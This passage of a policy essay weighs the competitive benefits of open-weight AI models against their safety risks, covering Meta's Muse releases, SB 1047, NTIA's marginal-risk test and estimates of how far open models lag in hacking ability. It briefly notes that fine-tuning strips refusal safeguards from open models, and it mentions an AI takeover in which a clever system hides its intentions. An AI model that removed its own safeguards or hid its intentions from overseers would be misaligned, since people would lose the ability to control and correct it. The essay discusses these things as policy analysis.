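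Open weights could discourage companies from investing in the next model. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, called them "inherently decelerationist" for this reason. Stout replied that Ball's position was inconsistent, because if the best models are so much more valuable, customers will keep paying for them. This holds only if a few months of high prices can cover the cost of training a model, which becomes less certain as training costs grow.

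Open developers face the same problem without the months of high prices. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) argued that open releases almost certainly do not pay for themselves, and that companies make them because investors are spending freely, openness brings prestige, and OpenAI and Anthropic are ahead. It predicted that a Chinese company that overtook them would probably stop publishing its weights. It is also unclear how well open developers could keep up on their own. The White House said in July 2026 that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distillation, training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. If so, Kimi K3, one of the main checks on Anthropic's prices, was built partly from Anthropic's own work.

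### Meta closes, and partly reopens

Khan warned the founders about companies that open first and close later. Meta became an example in April 2026, when it introduced Muse Spark, its first new model in a year, and kept the weights private. *Life After Llama* described this as a turn away from the strategy behind Meta's earlier models. But Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

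On 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, which has open weights and a permissive licence but is far smaller than the leading models and can run on a computer with a single graphics card (Reuters, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, 2026). In an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg warned against letting a few companies or governments control advanced AI. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) noted that Meta had struggled to keep up with its closed rivals. Meta also promised to open the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, but it launched that model with closed weights. In October it introduced Muse Wonder, which it called its most capable model yet, to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic (AsiaOne, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge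 Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). By December the best American open-weight model came from Amazon.

Meta's decision only partly fits Khan's account, in which a company closes its system once customers and developers can no longer leave. Meta closed its best model because it had fallen behind, after Llama met a lukewarm reception and other open models overtook it. Founders were right to expect that Meta might stop giving away its best models, but its customers could still keep the Llama weights they had and move to a Chinese model for something newer.

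Meta sought the data that Khan thought companies wanted from openness, but it did so with a closed model. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* describes a version of the API that costs 20 cents per million output tokens, less than a twentieth of the standard price, in exchange for letting Meta train future models on what customers send and receive. This fits Melissa Holyoak's broader version of Khan's warning better than Khan's own.

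The lawsuit that Khan cited to the founders as a precedent has so far failed. In November 2025, after a trial, Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta did not have a monopoly in social networking because it competes with YouTube and TikTok (Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026)). The FTC appealed, and in October 2026 it was still asking the appeals court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). The ruling concerned the state of the market and Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, so it did not settle whether Facebook had lured app developers in and then shut them out. It does show how hard it can be for the FTC to prove a monopoly years after the conduct in question.

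Other developers have tightened their terms while continuing to publish weights. Alderson found that Alibaba was releasing some models first, or only, through its API. The licence for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently. In August 2026, according to Tunguz, the Chinese company Z.ai began requiring companies that host models and have more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review before using its flagship GLM-5.3 commercially. DeepSeek, by contrast, made its licence more permissive.

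Few founders will run into these limits soon. Z.ai's limit applies to the largest cloud providers and might help smaller hosting companies compete with them. Terms that forbid rival products, which Khan feared, would do far more harm.

### The giants endorse open weights

On 24 July 2026, almost two years after Khan's speech, a group of companies published a letter that repeated much of her case. The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), included her broadest claim, that open weights create competition in chips, cloud computing and applications as well as models. The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026). Microsoft organised the letter, and within about a week 235 companies had signed, including Amazon, Y Combinator and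 OpenAI, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Google also signed. Anthropic did not, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he opposed a ban on open models.

Most of the large signatories had a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia supplies the chips that these models run on, and more model developers would mean more customers for it. Forlini noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to depend less on Nvidia by designing their own chips. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computers, and a company that spends less on a model can spend more on running it. OpenAI's interest is less obvious, since it mainly sells closed models, but Forlini suggested that it feared letting the government decide which models companies could offer. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) complained that self-interest on every side had kept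 the debate shallow.

The signatories' self-interest does not make them wrong, since a startup that wants cheaper models still benefits if Nvidia wants them too. In the letter, they ask the government for more computing power for startups and researchers, shared data and tools, and no premature restrictions on open models. They do not ask for action against exclusive cloud partnerships or against mergers that would give one company control of chip designs, both of which Khan had taken on at the FTC. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon could therefore sign the letter without giving up anything in the markets where they are strongest.

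Their support therefore fits the sceptics' view that open weights do little to threaten the companies that own the chips and clouds. Companies that make most of their money by selling access to models are under the most pressure, but even they can charge high prices for their newest models. A founder who replaces OpenAI's API with Kimi on Amazon's cloud depends less on OpenAI and more on Amazon, but can use a copy of the weights to move the model to another cloud.

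## Do the safety risks outweigh the gain?

The main safety objection to open weights is that a criminal who has downloaded them can keep using them whatever the developer later decides, just as a startup can. Hardly anyone put this objection to Khan directly. Bloomberg Government, and later WIRED, reported her remarks alongside the concerns of unnamed critics, and Transformer noted only that Khan had acknowledged some of the harms. Meta drew sharper criticism that week for releasing Llama 3.1.

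### Why a release is hard to undo

The developer of a closed model can try to stop misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what customers ask for, closing accounts, or withdrawing the model. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) explains that a developer who publishes the weights can no longer cut off access or moderate what people do. Removing the file from a website achieves little once others have copies. The French company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no one party can control it.

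Training a model to refuse is also less effective when its weights are public. Users can remove the refusals by fine-tuning and share the altered model with people who lack the skill to do this themselves. Some prompts get around a closed model's safeguards too, but its developer can block them for everyone once it learns of them.

Mark Zuckerberg answered these worries in the essay he published with Llama 3.1. He argued that outsiders could find and fix flaws in an open model, and that governments and companies with a lot of computing power could use similar models to keep less powerful criminals in check. In Time, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, replied that an attacker has to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time. Miotti said a virus can kill within days, while a treatment can take years to reach people. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life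 Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, added that some of the powerful actors Zuckerberg was counting on were authoritarian governments.

Zuckerberg's argument is most convincing for software, where a model that can find a security hole can also help the owner close it. It is much less convincing for biology, where extra computing power does not get a vaccine made and delivered in time.

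### The harms Khan named, and marginal risk

Whether these dangers justify restrictions depends on how much harm people could do without open weights. NTIA called the difference marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm if the weights are public − expected harm if they are not

The second term includes harm that people would do anyway with closed models, smaller models or older technology. Someone who wants to clone a voice for a scam, for instance, can try a commercial service, so only the additional fraud that open models make possible counts against them.

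The case against open models is stronger for Khan's other example, sexual imagery. A company running a closed image generator can refuse a request for abusive pictures and report the customer, but nobody monitors someone who runs an altered model at home. The NZ Herald reported in July 2024 that people had already used open-source AI tools to make images of child sexual abuse, and Europol expected such material to keep spreading. But these tools were image generators, so keeping Llama 3.1 closed would not have made them unavailable.

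Khan left out the harms that most worried the safety critics. The NTIA report ordered by President Biden was about models that could help non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control. The marginal risk of such harms can be large before anyone has been hurt, so past misuse is a poor guide to it.

NTIA received 332 public comments and concluded that the evidence did not show whether restrictions were needed. On 30 July 2024, five days after Khan's speech, NTIA (2024) advised the government to monitor the risks and restrict the release of weights later if necessary. The monitoring would include researching dangerous capabilities, conducting audits where appropriate, and measuring how long open models took to match closed ones.

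NTIA admitted that waiting for evidence had a drawback, because proof that a model was too dangerous to publish might come only after someone had built or published it. If a closed model reached the dangerous level first, the government would have some time to act, whereas an open model's weights would already be public.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener's bill would have made developers look for such dangers before release. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the operations threshold matched the one in Biden's executive order on AI. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, so the bill would not have covered it.

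Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent one. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. Khan had raised fraud and sexual imagery, which were far below this level of harm.

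Under the definition, a developer was not responsible for harm that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is close to NTIA's marginal-risk test. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's Attorney General could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum for a first violation would have been $10 million, plus any damages.

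Y Combinator and a group of startups opposed the bill in an open letter that June. They said it could hold back open-source AI and "undermine competition", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024). They also argued that the shutdown requirement could amount to a "de facto ban on open-source AI development", as ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported, because a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's machines.

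That objection was out of date by the time of Khan's speech. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already said, in its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, that developers would need to shut down only models they controlled (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). In a letter of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) said he had amended the bill to make this "crystal clear". The final text limits the duty to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". Wiener also rejected Y Combinator's claim that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. He wrote that the criminal penalty was for perjury, which means knowingly lying to the state.

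Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models* pointed out that the duties concerning altered copies were a more serious problem for open models. In July the bill still required "reasonable assurance" that neither a model nor its derivatives would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The journalist Timothy Lee, who attended the Y Combinator event, explained the problem in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. Meta could train a future Llama to refuse to help with a cyberattack, but it could not stop a stranger from undoing that training. Its lawyers might decide that keeping the weights private was the only safe option.

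Wiener told a sceptical audience of founders at the event, "I support open source," and said he had no wish to shut it down. Andrew Ng, who spoke next, said he would have a hard time knowing what he had to do to comply. Wiener's description of his intentions did not address Ng's worry about what a cautious company would do with a law it could not interpret.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supported the bill and was untroubled by Lee's example. If the bill stopped a company from releasing a model, he told Lee, that was "a sign that they should have been stopped". Lee thought this reasoning made sense for a threat to human survival but not for ordinary dangers. People can turn trucks into bombs, he wrote, and nobody expects a truck manufacturer to certify that no one ever will. Lee's comparison leaves out the bill's exception for harms to which a model contributes little, but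 he was right that the bill did not make clear whether a court would weigh a model's benefits to defenders against its use in an attack.

Legislators later replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take "reasonable care", which made it easier to defend a developer who had tested a model properly and found no dangerous abilities. They kept developers responsible for derivatives of their models, but anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning and used enough computing power would become the developer of a new model. A company whose tests showed that its model could help someone make a weapon would still have struggled to justify publishing it with safeguards that others could remove. The bill would therefore have restricted open weights very little at first, and more as models became more dangerous.

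The bill passed in late August with support well beyond the safety groups. Transformer had reported a July poll in which 59% of Californian voters favoured it and 20% were against. Anthropic opposed the July version and asked the state to penalise companies after harm occurred instead of enforcing rules beforehand.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) had little to do with Y Combinator's complaint and did not mention open models. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, ignoring how people used them, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. In 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered a successor, SB 53, which addressed risks of more than 100 deaths or serious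 injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and had no shutdown requirement. Newsom signed a later version that September.

### Would existing law be enough?

Andy Jung of TechFreedom, who opposed any new law of this kind, wrongly said at an FTC meeting in July 2024 that SB 1047 "would create a state agency to license open-weight AI models". The bill treated open and closed models alike, and no developer would have needed the state's permission to train or release one. According to Transformer's *Wiener*, the senator had turned down proposals for a licensing system. The June version came closest to licensing, as it would have required a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before release from 2028. The final bill required yearly audits instead.

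Jung's argument that the FTC could already deal with consumer harms was stronger. A voice-cloning scam is deceptive whatever kind of model the scammer uses. Wiener similarly told Y Combinator that people harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer, and that his bill therefore added less liability than founders feared.

This works less well for a catastrophe. A defender of the bill told Transformer that making mass murder illegal would not stop a terrorist group, and that by the time anyone went to jail "the train has already left the station". A fine or lawsuit deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, which may be a small fraction of the damage. Even with ordinary fraud, the FTC has to find the scammer, and someone running an open model at home has no account with a developer for investigators to trace.

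### How much warning do closed models give?

The delay that NTIA wanted to measure matters a great deal for hacking because defenders can use it to find and fix weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate of the delay in July 2026. The most capable open model it tested was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. On narrow hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it was closer to Opus 4.5, from the previous November. These results put open models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

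In October 2026 Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months. The two groups made their estimates separately, so the higher figure does not show that the gap had grown again. Both estimates suggest that open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability, where Epoch had found a gap of about four months.

In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had recorded. Anthropic at first gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, so that they could secure their software before others had similar tools. A developer cannot limit access in this way after publishing a model's weights. By Epoch's estimate, the best open models in October roughly matched closed ones from March or April, so defenders had about half a year to prepare.

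The Decoder adds that open models have safeguards that users can easily bypass, and that they cost much less to run than closed models that perform as well. The low cost also helps defenders, including small companies that could not afford the best closed model. But defenders must also fix the flaws they find, and many organisations are slow to install patches.

The cases for competition and safety conflict most directly over how quickly open models catch up. Catching up sooner helps startups but gives defenders less time to prepare.

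### The dispute in 2026

By 2026 few prominent companies were openly calling for a ban on open weights. Anthropic did not sign the letter supporting them that July, but it said it supported "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities", according to Scott Alexander's essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander observed that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If the industry is right, Anthropic's support might soon exclude the best open models.

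Zuckerberg had also become more cautious for a time. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" as its systems approached superintelligence, Fortune (2025) reported. A year later he was again arguing that advanced AI should be "broadly distributed" (quoted in Chan).

In 2024 critics feared that Chinese companies would build on American open models, but by the summer of 2026 American startups were building on Chinese ones. Alexander wrote that parts of the Trump administration were hostile to open weights because of China but had not asked for a complete ban. The US government decided against a ban that summer, and by early December Congress had not passed a law restricting the release of weights.

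A ban on Chinese models would mainly affect people who obey the law, such as a startup using Kimi K3, because criminals could still download the model from a foreign website. Supporters of open weights wanted the government to help American companies produce better open models instead. American developers would be easier for US officials to inspect and for US courts to reach. That might reassure customers who suspect hidden flaws in Chinese models, but it would not prevent misuse, because users can fine-tune the safeguards out of American weights just as easily.

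Alexander favoured waiting, although he belongs to the movement most worried that a superintelligent AI could take over. He reasoned that the public resists precautions until a disaster happens and then demands them, so safety campaigners should save their influence for dangers that would give no warning. An AI takeover might come without warning because a clever system would hide its intentions. With criminal hacking, the first few billion dollars of damage would push governments to act long before the internet collapsed.

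Alexander applied the same reasoning to biological terrorism. Most such attacks fail, and the median number of deaths in the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list is zero. He expected AI to make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and thought that even a small AI-assisted attack would lead to a ban. He acknowledged the best objection, which is that attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that the small attack might never come.

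If terrorists attempt a biological attack once every two years on average, at random, and AI goes from slightly useful to extremely dangerous in one year, the chance that nobody makes an attempt during that year is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. The world would then more likely than not get no warning from an attempted biological attack. If AI encouraged more people to try, and there were two attempts a year, the chance of no attempt would fall to e^(−2), or about 14%. Both rates are invented, but Alexander expects attempts to become more frequent, and he thinks that hacking would alarm governments in any case.

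His plan also relies on a ban that comes after the damage, when people already have the weights. Governments would still have some control over the largest models, because these are more likely to run in commercial data centres, as NTIA noted. Officials could order cloud companies to stop hosting Kimi K3, which needs dozens of chips. They could do much less about a model like Meta's Muse Glimmer, which runs on a single graphics card.
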